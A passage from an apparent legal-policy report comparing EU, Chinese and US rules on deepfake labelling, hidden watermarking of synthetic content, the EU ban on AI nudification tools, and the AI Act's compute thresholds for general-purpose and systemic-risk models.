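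| Intent | To injure a candidate or influence an election | To deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence an election | Actual malice, and intent to harm a candidate's reputation or deceive voters | None, but the advertiser must know that the performer is synthetic |
| Medium | Video, sound or images | Video only | Video, sound or images | Visual and audiovisual advertisements |
| Subject | Any individual | A real person | A candidate on the ballot | A performer whom nobody could recognise as a real one |
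| Time window | 90 days before a party's nominating convention, or once absentee voting has begun | 30 days before an election | 60 days before an election | None |

The Texas law covers only video, so it does not apply to a cloned voice in a phone call to voters. Its 30-day window may also exclude a video first published six weeks before polling day, even if voters can still find it online when they vote.

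California's test for realism handles photo processing well because it compares the altered recording with the original instead of with reality. Noise reduction doesn't change a viewer's impression of what a candidate did, so the law doesn't cover it. But the 2019 wording fits fully AI-generated scenes badly, because they have no original to compare. California also exempts satire and parody, and lets people distribute a manipulated recording if they attach a notice disclosing the manipulation. Minnesota's law has no exemption for labelled content.

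Minnesota also requires that the fake depend substantially on technical means, not on one person's skill at impersonating another. A comedian's imitation of the governor is not a deepfake, but a video that achieves the same effect with ordinary editing software may be. The law therefore covers a broader range of technology than the AI Act, though it is much narrower in every other respect.

The Minnesota and Texas election laws differ most clearly from the EU's in requiring intent. A prosecutor has to prove what the person who spread the video wanted to achieve, whereas the EU test concerns only the content and its audience. The election laws also impose no duties on the company that built the video generator, so while campaigns have a reason to be careful about what they publish, the developer has very little reason to change the product.

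### One advertisement in all three systems

A skincare company hires an agency to make a short video advertisement and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. The agency uses an AI video generator to create a realistic woman who does not exist. She applies the cream and says her skin feels softer. The ad has no story or joke.

Under the Commission's interpretation of EU law, the video is a deepfake because the woman could plausibly exist and viewers would take her for a real customer. The agency must label the video, but the skincare company is not a deployer. The lighter rule for creative works does not apply because the video is close to the Commission's example of a synthetic influencer.

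In China, the provider's duty to label the video depends on what its generator creates. This one creates faces and speech, both of which are on the list of services with strict labelling, so the provider has to add a visible label. Under the 2025 measures, the provider may supply an unlabelled file on request, but it must first make the user's responsibility clear and must keep a record for at least six months. Whoever posts the video online has to declare that AI made it.

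In the United States, the three election laws do not apply because the woman is neither a candidate nor a real person. New York's law does apply, because it covers figures like her, which it calls "synthetic performers". Since June 2026, anyone who produces an advertisement and knows that it contains a synthetic performer has had to disclose this conspicuously. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one, far below the EU's maximum of €15 million.

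| Law | Does it cover the invented woman? | Who must see to a visible label? | What would change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, because she could plausibly exist | The agency | An obvious cartoon needs no label, and an evidently creative story needs a lighter one |
| China's deep synthesis and labelling rules | Yes, because the service generates faces and speech | The generator's provider, and whoever posts the video | The agency can ask for an unlabelled file and take over the duty |
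| New York's advertising law | Yes, as a synthetic performer | Whoever produces the advertisement, if they know | An audio-only advertisement is outside the law |
| Minnesota, Texas and California election laws | No | Nobody | A fake of a candidate close to an election, made with the required intent |

Replacing the woman with a convincing copy of a famous actor changes the result under some laws but not others. The EU still requires the same label, and the actor's own rights also apply. China also requires the prompt about consent. New York's advertising law no longer applies, because viewers can recognise the performer as a real person, so the copy falls under other laws on the use of someone's likeness. The election laws still do not apply unless the actor is running for office or appears in a fake intended to influence a vote in Minnesota or Texas.

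An advertiser running one campaign everywhere may label every version, which would satisfy these laws and save the cost of separate edits. A label on an ad shown in Ohio would therefore be weak evidence of what Ohio's law requires.

### From labelling an image to banning a tool

A label does little for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, because the harm does not depend on viewers believing the image is real. Meding and Sorge cite several scholars who criticised the AI Act's transparency rules for protecting the people who see deepfakes and neglecting the people depicted in them. State laws on sexual deepfakes mostly punish whoever makes or shares the image. The EU has now gone further and prohibited certain AI systems altogether.

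Lawmakers added the ban late in the negotiations on the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026), it was not part of the original plan and followed a prominent AI controversy. Sexualised images of real people from the chatbot Grok had caused an outcry early in the year. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) dates the provisional agreement to 7 May and the Parliament's vote to 16 June.

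The new Article 5(1)(ba) of the AI Act, reproduced in the non-profit Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), bans placing on the market, putting into service or using AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activities. The ban does not apply if the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". A parallel provision covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

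A provider breaks the ban if its system's purpose is to make such images, as with "nudification" apps that remove clothes from photos. A provider of a general image generator also breaks it if the generator foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images and lacks adequate safeguards. Results that require significant technical modification do not count. The safeguards must reliably prevent the images and correct misuse.

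If a user can upload a colleague's photo, type a plain request and get a nude image in half of all attempts, the result is foreseeable and reproducible, and the safeguards have failed. If a tester gets one such image in 50,000 attempts with elaborate prompts, it is hard to call the result reproducible. The regulation gives no number for the cases in between, so the provider has to judge how many failures are too many.

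The lawmakers' explanatory statements, collected in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, list possible safeguards, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and responding to reports. These count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce the chance of them. The provider also has to allow for foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards. A filter that met the standard in 2026 may therefore fail it later, once competitors have better ones.

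In its April 2026 position paper, *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, the civil society group AlgorithmWatch had asked for more protection for providers. It argued that a provider who takes proper precautions should not be liable when other people misuse the system or break its safeguards, and it was particularly concerned about open-source developers.

The final text meets part of this request. Under it, a provider is not responsible for results that require significant technical modification, and the assessment of corrective measures takes into account how the provider released the system, including open-source release. But a user who gets past a filter with a cleverly worded prompt has not modified the system, so the provider has to guard against such prompts if it could have foreseen them.

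In the ban, "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, so the ban covers an authentic-looking body on the surface of Mars but not a cartoon. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the body parts that count as intimate and excludes partially nude images that show none of them. A system that can put a real person in a bikini, but nothing more revealing, may therefore remain lawful under the ban even if the person never agreed. The ban also does not cover changing the background or brightness of an existing intimate image, as long as the edit does not expose more or alter the sexual activity. A provider who offers a system for making intimate images with consent needs a reliable way to collect and prove that consent.

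A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such images, so an accidental result is not a violation. Because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, the ban on use appears not to cover a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home, though national criminal law may. The AI Act addresses that case through the company that supplied the tool. Michael McNamara, one of the MEPs who led the Parliament's work, described this as stopping the images "at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*).

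For developers, the ban differs from the deepfake definition because it applies to the system before anyone has published anything. A developer can comply only by changing what the system will readily produce or by withdrawing it, whereas a publisher can meet the labelling duty by adding a notice to each item it covers. Jarovsky points out that companies slightly larger than the EU's small and medium-sized firms face the lower of two possible maximum fines if they fail to mark content, but the higher one if they break the ban.

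The Commission has not finished explaining how it will apply the safeguards test. A consultation on draft guidelines runs until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), a Swedish news report. Developers of general image generators therefore have to choose their filters before they know what the Commission will consider adequate, and those who fear the larger fine have reason to block more than the ban covers.

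Providers of dedicated nudification sites have no such uncertainty, because their systems exist to make these images and the definition plainly covers them. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular sites still accessible in the EU on 3 December, when the ban was one day old. That was too soon to judge the ban, and whether the sites stay online now depends on the national authorities that enforce it.

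## How the three systems define synthetic content

Most AI output deceives nobody and is not a deepfake, but the developer of the tool may still have to mark it. The EU, China and California all require hidden marks in synthetic content but define the term differently. The EU exempts edits that keep the meaning of a person's own material, China has almost no exemptions, and California leaves out text.

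### The four conditions in Article 50(2)

The European Commission reads Article 50(2) of the AI Act as requiring a provider to mark output when the product is an AI system, it can generate or manipulate synthetic content, the content is audio, image, video or text, and no exception applies.

Both narrow and general systems can qualify, including logo generators, chatbots and agents (software that carries out a task for its user in several steps). A program that only selects or arranges existing material generates nothing, so a music service need not mark its playlists. A smart meter that records electricity use is excluded for the same reason.

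Generating means making new material, and manipulating means altering material that already exists. Content that is partly human-made still counts, so a song with a human singer and an AI backing track is synthetic content.

The list of media is closed, but the Commission interprets it to include newer formats, such as virtual reality, which counts as video. A finished 3D asset needs a mark, but the mesh that gives it its shape does not. An agent's intermediate reasoning and web requests don't need one either, but an email it writes to a customer does, because it is text that a person will read.

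### What the EU leaves unmarked

The Commission interprets the marking duty by its purpose, which is to help people tell AI content from other content. Output that no person is meant to interpret, check or act on therefore does not need a mark. That includes traffic between machines, as long as nobody sees it. Single words, interface labels and icon-sized graphics do not need a mark either.

Source code is the most valuable exclusion for many developers. The exclusion covers scripts, database queries, configuration files, and comments in ordinary language if they form an integral part of the code. A coding assistant that also writes the user manual would presumably have to mark the manual, because customers read it as text.

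Two exceptions concern editing. One covers AI that only assists with standard editing, and the other covers AI that does not substantially alter the input or its meaning. In both cases the Commission considers whether the change affects the content's meaning, style or intent. Its examples put the line here:

| Medium | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar, translating, transcribing a conversation | Summarising, or rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
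| Images | Removing red-eye or dust spots, blurring faces, colouring a black-and-white photo | Replacing a face, changing body shape or skin colour, removing a person if that changes the picture's meaning |
| Sound | Reducing noise, evening out volume | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice |
| Video | Limited stabilisation, rescaling | Realistic footage of events that did not happen |

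A translation needs no mark, though it replaces every word of the original, while a summary can need one even if it repeats the author's own phrases. The Commission's test explains most of this difference, since a faithful translation keeps the whole message and summarizing involves choosing what to leave out. The test is harder to apply to a poem, because translation can change its style a great deal. A translation tool with a "make it more formal" button is harder still to classify, because the Commission exempts minor stylistic polishing but requires a mark for rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning.

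Lawyers have had trouble keeping up with what counts as exempt. *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026), an August guide from the law firm Orrick, lists translation as not exempt, as the Commission's May draft did. It also lists black-and-white conversion as both exempt and not exempt.

### Internal tools and live content

Industrial and business-to-business tools are exempt only if they produce strictly technical output for a pre-defined group of professionals, with no intention to share it outside the company. The professionals may work for the provider or the deployer, and safeguards such as restricted accounts must prevent foreseeable misuse.

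A turbine maker can leave AI-drafted repair instructions unmarked if only its own engineers can open them, but the exemption no longer applies if it sends them to a customer's mechanics. An AI-written staff newsletter needs a mark even if it stays inside the company, because it is not technical.

Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* (2026) lists the exemption's conditions as no outside sharing, a controlled environment and safeguards against misuse. A company that followed the law firm's list would probably leave the newsletter unmarked. The exemption is also awkward for software vendors, because they owe the duty to mark, but their customers' use of the output largely determines whether the conditions hold. A vendor that wants to rely on the exemption therefore has to restrict its customers through contracts or software design.

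Studios that make films, games or advertisements with AI need to mark only the final output, not the intermediate material that stays inside the production process. Momentary content, such as a scene that a game generates during play, can go unmarked if marking it is technically unfeasible, nobody records, stores or shares it, and the players know that AI makes it, for example from a notice at the start of the session. A game that lets players save clips would have trouble relying on this exception for the clips.

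Car navigation systems have a lighter duty instead of an exemption. Such products need only metadata if they keep their output from leaving the device.

### What the Code of Practice settles

The guidelines explain which output needs a mark. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in June, explains how to mark it. Article 50(2) requires marking and detection to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. Instead of working out for themselves how much robustness that means, developers can mostly follow the Code's list of measures.

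Signatories must normally mark content in two layers. The first is metadata with a digital signature that reveals tampering. A screenshot removes metadata, so signatories must also put an imperceptible watermark in the content. The watermark should survive compression, cropping, translation into another language and back, and printing and scanning, as far as technically feasible.

A chat reply has no file to hold metadata, so the Code accepts a watermark alone for such free-form text, but only if the text is longer than 200 tokens. Tokens are the word fragments that language models process, and 200 of them make roughly 150 English words.

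Text watermarks are harder to detect reliably in short passages. Many work by secretly favouring some tokens over others. In an invented example, half of all tokens are on the favoured list, and the watermark raises their share of the text from 50% to 60%. A watermarked passage of 200 tokens then contains about 120 favoured tokens, and an unmarked one would reach that number by chance about once in 350 cases. A watermarked passage of 50 tokens contains about 30, which an unmarked one would reach about once in ten. A detector that flagged such short passages on this evidence would wrongly attribute much human writing to AI.

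The Code's 200-token threshold exempts some text from watermarking that the law counts as synthetic content. A 100-word AI summary is synthetic content under Article 50(2) because it is far more than a caption or a single word, but a signatory that delivers it in a chat window need not watermark it. If the user exports the summary as a PDF, the signatory must add signed metadata, because PDFs support it.

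Signatories must also provide a free way to detect their marks. A service with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who send very large numbers of requests if detection is costly to run. Signatories can limit access to the detector for free-form text to verified experts such as journalists and researchers, since it makes more mistakes. By 2 February 2027 they must make their watermark detectors work with those of other companies. The law firm Freshfields notes that an earlier draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video, while the final Code lists it only as one way to make detectors work together.

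The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded on 8 and 9 July that the Code was adequate, according to Reed Smith. This makes a signatory's position more predictable, because authorities will focus on whether it has carried out the Code's measures and may count those measures in its favour when setting a fine. A provider that does not sign has to show that its own methods work, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

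Signing the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, and it does not determine what falls within the scope of Article 50. Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), written before the guidelines appeared, pointed out that the Commission had left that question to the guidelines. A signatory still has to decide whether removing a minister from a photo needs a mark. The Code lowers the risk of a fine for output the provider marks, since the authorities accept the method, but not for output the provider wrongly leaves unmarked. Once the marking system is running, marking one more doubtful image costs very little, so the Code gives a cautious developer a reason to mark all borderline output.

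### China's two labels

China's 2025 measures define synthetic content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes "or other information" generated or synthesised by AI technology, according to the translation in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). Unlike the EU's closed list, this one is open, and the definition has no exception for standard editing. Earlier rules were narrower. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), an analysis of the system's first ten months, traces them to a 2019 regulation that covered only non-authentic audio and video made with deep learning or virtual reality.

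China requires an implicit (hidden) label on all synthetic content, and an explicit (visible or audible) label only where the output may mislead the public. The hidden label records that AI made the content, who provided the service and a reference number. It stays even when a user asks for a version without the explicit label. Regulators encourage watermarks but do not require them, so a provider can comply with a hidden label that a screenshot removes.

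A mandatory Chinese national standard, GB 45438-2025, specifies how labels must look and sound. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, a label on an image or video must contain a term for AI and a word such as "generated", in letters at least 5% as high as the picture's shortest side. On a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel video, the letters must be at least 54 pixels high and stay on screen for at least two seconds. A provider can label sound with a spoken notice or with the rhythm short-long-short-short, which is Morse code for "AI".

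The standard also affects how much content needs a visible label. Its appendix lists all text-to-image, music and text-to-video generation as typical cases of services that may confuse the public. On that reading, even the flying sphinx needs a visible label. The appendix is only informative, and OCPL notes that no rule clearly defines what counts as confusing. A provider could argue that a fantasy image needs no label because nobody would believe it, but the regulator's own examples would count against that argument.

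China's rule for internal tools is simpler because its standard defines a provider as someone who offers generation services to the public, including through a programming interface. A company that builds a tool for its own engineers therefore falls outside the definition and doesn't have to show that the output is technical.

### Confirmed, possible and suspected

Chinese platforms have to grade what their users upload. The grade depends on the evidence that the platform has:

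| Evidence | What the platform tells viewers | Value in the file's metadata |
|---|---|---|
| The metadata shows that AI made the content | It is AI-generated | 1 |
| No such metadata, but the uploader declares it | It may be AI-generated | 2 |
| Neither, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI | It is suspected of being AI-generated | 3 |

When a user truthfully declares that content is synthetic, the platform labels it only as content that "may be" synthetic, presumably because it cannot check the declaration. The platform then adds its own name and reference number to the metadata, so the "may be" label stays with the file when someone downloads it and posts it elsewhere.

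The suspected grade depends on detection software, which is weak on mixed content. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on fully AI-made images but 55% on real images with one part edited by AI. Platforms also flag human work. Some digital artists have started livestreaming their drawing to prove they didn't use AI.

The grades apply to content whose origin the platform has to establish after the fact, so platforms face most of the uncertainty. The generator's provider knows that AI made the output, so China's definition leaves the provider very little to judge about the hidden mark.

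### California's covered provider

California's AI Transparency Act places its duties on a "covered provider". The original definition, in AGORA's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), was a person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that has over a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state. This threshold applied to each system separately and included users outside California. A company with two image generators of 600,000 monthly users each would have had no duties under the act, while a Berlin service with 1.1 million would have had to comply if Californians could use it.

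This clear threshold applied for less than two months. The duties began on 2 August 2026, and on 30 September California enacted SB 1000, which abolished the threshold with immediate effect (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026). The Act now covers anyone who produces a publicly accessible generative system, regardless of how many people use it. The period was too short to show whether any developer kept its user numbers down or split a product to stay below the threshold.

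The definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text, but the duties cover only images, video and audio, probably because of the harm legislators had in mind. *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026), the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the amending bill, begins by describing recordings and still images as "powerful evidence of the truth", a status that written text has never had.

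Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) describes the duties as they stood in August. The provider had to put a hidden mark, called a "latent disclosure", in the content. It also had to offer users a free detection tool and a "manifest disclosure", a visible or audible label that they could choose to add. The penalty is $5,000 per violation for each day it continues, so a 30-day violation can cost $150,000.

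The version of SB 1000 that Morgan Lewis described removed the duty to offer the visible label, as did the version before the Senate committee in April, so California has probably moved to hidden marks alone. The version Morgan Lewis described also replaced the detection tool with a "disclosure verification tool" under stricter privacy limits, and set a 72-hour deadline, down from 96, for revoking the licence of a customer who disables the marks.

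The EU and California rules were meant to fit together, and their duties overlap for pictures and sound, but they are not identical. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), published by Sen. Becker's office, includes a statement in which the chairs of the EU Code's working group on providers call the two sets of rules aligned. In August, however, California's hidden mark had to include the AI system's name and version and the date, whereas the Code only encourages providers to name the system. A company that did the minimum for the EU could have fallen short in California.

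AB 853, the amendment that delayed the Act's start, also extends it beyond generators. From January 2027, large platforms must detect and show provenance data (information about where content came from), and hosting sites may not knowingly offer generators that don't put the hidden marks in their output. The Act will also cover makers of cameras and recorders from 2028.

### Six outputs compared

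The table assumes that the public can use the service in all three places. "Hidden" means marking and "visible" means labelling. The table covers only the provider's duties. In the EU, a publisher may also have to add its own label.

| Output | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 600-word essay from a chatbot | Hidden | Hidden in files, and visible | Nothing |
| A translation of a person's article | Nothing | Hidden in files, and probably visible | Nothing |
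| Source code | Nothing | Hidden in principle, and visible if a chatbot writes it | Nothing |
| A portrait with red-eye and colour corrected | Nothing | Probably hidden, and visible if identity features change significantly | Hidden if a generative system's edit counts as AI-generated |
| A cloned voice reading a new script | Hidden | Hidden and visible | Hidden |
| A game scene generated during play | Hidden, unless the exemption for live content applies | Hidden in files, and visible | Depends on the narrowed entertainment exemption |

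The essay separates California from the others because California's duties concern media that people treat as recordings. A company that offers only a text chatbot has no marking duty in California, but it must watermark long replies if it follows the EU Code. If it adds an image generator, California's duties apply to the images but still not to the text.

The EU and China treat AI translation differently. The Commission compares the translation with what the person wrote, and a faithful translation adds nothing of substance. China's definition depends on whether AI generated the text, so providers there do not make that comparison. The Chinese standard's list of services that need visible labels includes any service that can generate or significantly alter content, which would probably cover a translation app.

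The Commission excludes source code because computers run it. The Chinese measures have no such exclusion, so they appear to cover code as a form of text. The hidden label they require goes in a file header, which a plain script file doesn't have. A provider can add a notice to the chat window, but the hidden label is hard to apply to such a file.

In the EU, removing red-eye from a portrait needs no mark, but substantially reshaping the face does. China makes a similar distinction, but only for the visible label. California's Act, as Morgan Lewis describes it, has no exception for standard editing, but it applies to generative systems and to AI-generated content. Removing red-eye with an ordinary filter therefore falls outside the Act, but the same correction may be covered if an image generator redraws the eyes.

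All three systems require a hidden mark in the cloned voice because it is new audio and no editing exception applies. They differ over who must tell the listener that the voice is synthetic. In China the provider must add the notice itself, while in the EU whoever publishes the recording must do so if it is a deepfake. The Commission exempts synthetic voices from marking in one case, when a person with a disability uses a customised voice to speak their own words.

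The Commission considers whether the game scene remains after the session ends. China's definition includes virtual scenes, so the game must show a label on its opening screen. The same notice would also help a studio in the EU, which can leave scenes unmarked only if players know that AI generates them. California originally excluded games made entirely of content not generated by users, whether or not the scenes were kept. SB 1000 narrowed that exclusion, so a studio that relied on the August text has to check whether its game still qualifies.

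## How the three systems define general-purpose AI

Marking and labelling duties cover AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, and what people make with them. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI cover the model inside such a system. A model is the trained network, and it needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system. One company may therefore have to mark the pictures made by the image generator it sells, while another has the general-purpose AI duties for the model inside it.

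The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose AI models. The Council and the Parliament added one during the negotiations, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. California and New York have since passed laws that cover only the largest models, which they call by a different name. Chinese regulators have no such category and instead look at whether a company offers generative AI to the public.

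### From "generality" to a number

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. The definition mentions large-scale self-supervision but does not require it. In self-supervision, a model learns from raw data without human labels, for example by predicting the next word. The definition applies however the company puts the model on the market. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

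A developer cannot tell from these words how many tasks make a wide range, or how well a model must do them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge this, and add that a precise list of tasks would not be feasible. The Commission instead uses an "indicative criterion", under which a model should count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

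The Commission based the number on recital 98, an explanatory statement at the front of the Act. It says a model should count as general if it has at least a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers it learns, and was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision at scale. The Commission estimated the compute used to train eight models of roughly that size and concluded that 10^23 was typical. It had consulted on a different figure, but decided that several of the smaller models behind that figure were unrepresentative because universities and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

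Language is on the list because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which no other medium allows to the same extent. The Commission accepts that image and video generators usually have a narrower range, but considers their output flexible enough for many different tasks.

### Working out the compute

For most large language models, a developer can estimate training compute with a short formula:

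C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, roughly two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

A model with 1 billion parameters and 17 trillion training tokens therefore needs 6 × 10^9 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or 1.02 × 10^23, which is just over the threshold. The table compares it with two of the Commission's anonymous examples and a larger invented model.

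| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's Model A | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| Invented small model | 1 billion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10^23 | Yes, barely |
| The Commission's Model C | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Invented large model | 120 billion | 15 trillion | 1.08 × 10^25 | Yes, and above the systemic-risk line too |

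Model A has more than six times as many parameters as Model C but falls below the threshold, because its developer used far less data. However, Recital 98 supports classifying Model A as general-purpose, since it has well over a billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens is a large amount of data by most standards. The provider of such a model could rely on the Commission's threshold, but a court that gave more weight to the recital might disagree.

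A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. One image model in the guidelines took 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 300 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the total is about 10^23 operations.

Providers may choose any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and must document their assumptions. A provider that reports 0.9 × 10^23, which is below the threshold, may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^23, which is above it, and still have made an acceptable estimate.

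### Large models with narrow abilities

The compute test is only a starting point. A model that meets it is still not general-purpose if it can perform only a narrow set of tasks competently. The Commission illustrates this with models trained on 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold:

| What the developer trained the model to do | Does it meet the indicative criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
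| Process a broad range of text from the internet | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribe speech, or read text aloud | Yes, because it generates language | No |
| Sharpen images or fill in missing parts | Yes, in the Commission's view | No |
| Compose songs from prompts and lyrics | Yes, because sung lyrics are speech | No |
| Make sound effects, with poor-quality speech | Yes | No |
| Play chess or video games | No | No |
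| Model the weather or physical systems | No | No |

Every "no" in the last column applies only if the model has just the narrow ability. If a transcription model could also answer questions about the recording and draft a reply, its provider could not rely on the example.

The distinction between music models and image models is hard to defend. The Commission's guidelines treat text-to-image models as potentially general because they can produce a wide range of visual outputs, but treat composing music as one narrow task, even though a music model can produce film scores, advertising jingles and lullabies. The Commission may be right that people put pictures to more varied uses, but it does not explain how to count tasks in either medium.

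Programming models raise the same difficulty in a more valuable market. The Commission counts code as text, so a model trained only on code with 10^24 FLOP meets the criterion. Whether it is general-purpose depends on whether writing a database query, finding a security flaw and explaining a program are distinct tasks or one task. The guidelines give no example of such a model. Many programming models also handle ordinary language well, so they would be difficult to present as narrow.

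A model below the 10^23 threshold can also be general-purpose if, exceptionally, it can do a wide range of tasks competently. Developers who train small models very efficiently therefore cannot rely on the threshold to keep their models outside the definition. The European Commission's short web summary, *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), leaves out both exceptions and presents the test as if it were a rule.

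### Releases, versions and internal use

The duties begin when a provider places a model on the EU market, even for free, for example by offering it for download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot. Using a model internally also triggers them if it is essential to a product or service for other people, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, therefore warns companies not to assume that an in-house model is out of scope.

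Pre-training is the main training run that gives a model its general abilities. The European Commission treats everything that the same provider builds on one large pre-training run as a single model. Further training by that provider does not create a new model, even if the provider releases the result under a new name.

This matters for models on the market before 2 August 2025, which do not have to comply until 2 August 2027. A release in December 2026 could also have until then if it is built on a pre-training run whose model was on the market before the 2025 date. The European Commission confirms this in its FAQ, and adds that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to tell whether a release is a new model.

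Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, the same ceiling as for failures to mark content.

### The systemic-risk presumption

The Act sets stricter duties for models with "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. A model is presumed to have these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold the July 2026 amendments left unchanged, according to the European Commission's *Article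 51* page.

Under the guidelines, providers have to count compute more broadly for the 10^25 threshold than for the 10^23 threshold. For 10^23, they count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. For 10^25, they count cumulative compute, including the compute used to generate private synthetic data for training. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 counts. A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 for training and 3 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data has therefore used 1.1 × 10^25 and exceeded the threshold. The European Commission's answers to frequent questions are less precise and use "cumulative" for both thresholds.

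The guidelines do not count compute used for evaluations, failed experiments, or generating synthetic data that anyone can access. They also do not count compute used to train the parent model in distillation, where one model learns from another's output. This gives developers some room to stay under the threshold.

A provider must estimate a model's training compute before the large pre-training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the total will cross 10^25 floating-point operations. The duty to notify can therefore arise before the model exists. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains the method.

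A provider can contest the presumption in its notification, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and the stricter duties apply while the Commission decides. The provider can't rely on good safeguards, because the Commission's view is that managing a model's risks well does not remove them. It has a better chance if it can show that the model is not among the most advanced.

That argument gets easier to make over time. The 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission changes it, but the most advanced models keep improving, and the Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP might match the leading models one year and be well behind them two years later. Its provider would have to notify the Commission at either point, but could make a much stronger case for an exemption at the later one.

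When the European Commission considers designating a model below the threshold, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data, the training compute, what the model can do and how many people use it. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. The Commission says a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive.

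A provider whose model is below 10^25 does not have to notify anyone or follow the safety duties unless the Commission designates the model. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider, which can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The provider of a popular model at 8 × 10^24 therefore knows its current duties but cannot tell whether they will change. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the Commission must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models.

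### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep the technical documentation or prepare the information for companies that build on the model. Those based outside the EU also do not need a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, because releasing a model does not reveal what its developer trained it on. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page.

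To qualify, the provider must publish the weights (the parameters that determine how the model behaves) along with information on the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission interprets these conditions strictly:

- **Disqualifying terms:** research-only use, a ban on redistribution, a separate licence for some commercial uses, or extra conditions once a user's product reaches a certain size.
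- **Acceptable terms:** crediting the developer, sharing modified versions on the same terms, and proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights.

Many models that their makers call "open" fail this test. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, a size condition of the kind the Commission excludes. Few companies are that large, but the condition disqualifies the licence for everyone.

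The provider must not make money from access to the model either. Charging commercial users disqualifies the model from the exemption, and so does offering it only on the provider's own website with advertisements. Collecting users' personal data in exchange for access generally disqualifies it too, unless the data is used only to keep the model secure. The provider can still sell optional support or a premium version, as long as the basic model remains free and usable without them.

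Crossing 10^25 FLOPs of training compute changes more for an open-source provider than for a closed one. The open-source provider has to start on the documentation and safety duties at the same time, whereas the closed provider already keeps the documentation and only adds the safety duties.

### When a modified model gets a new provider

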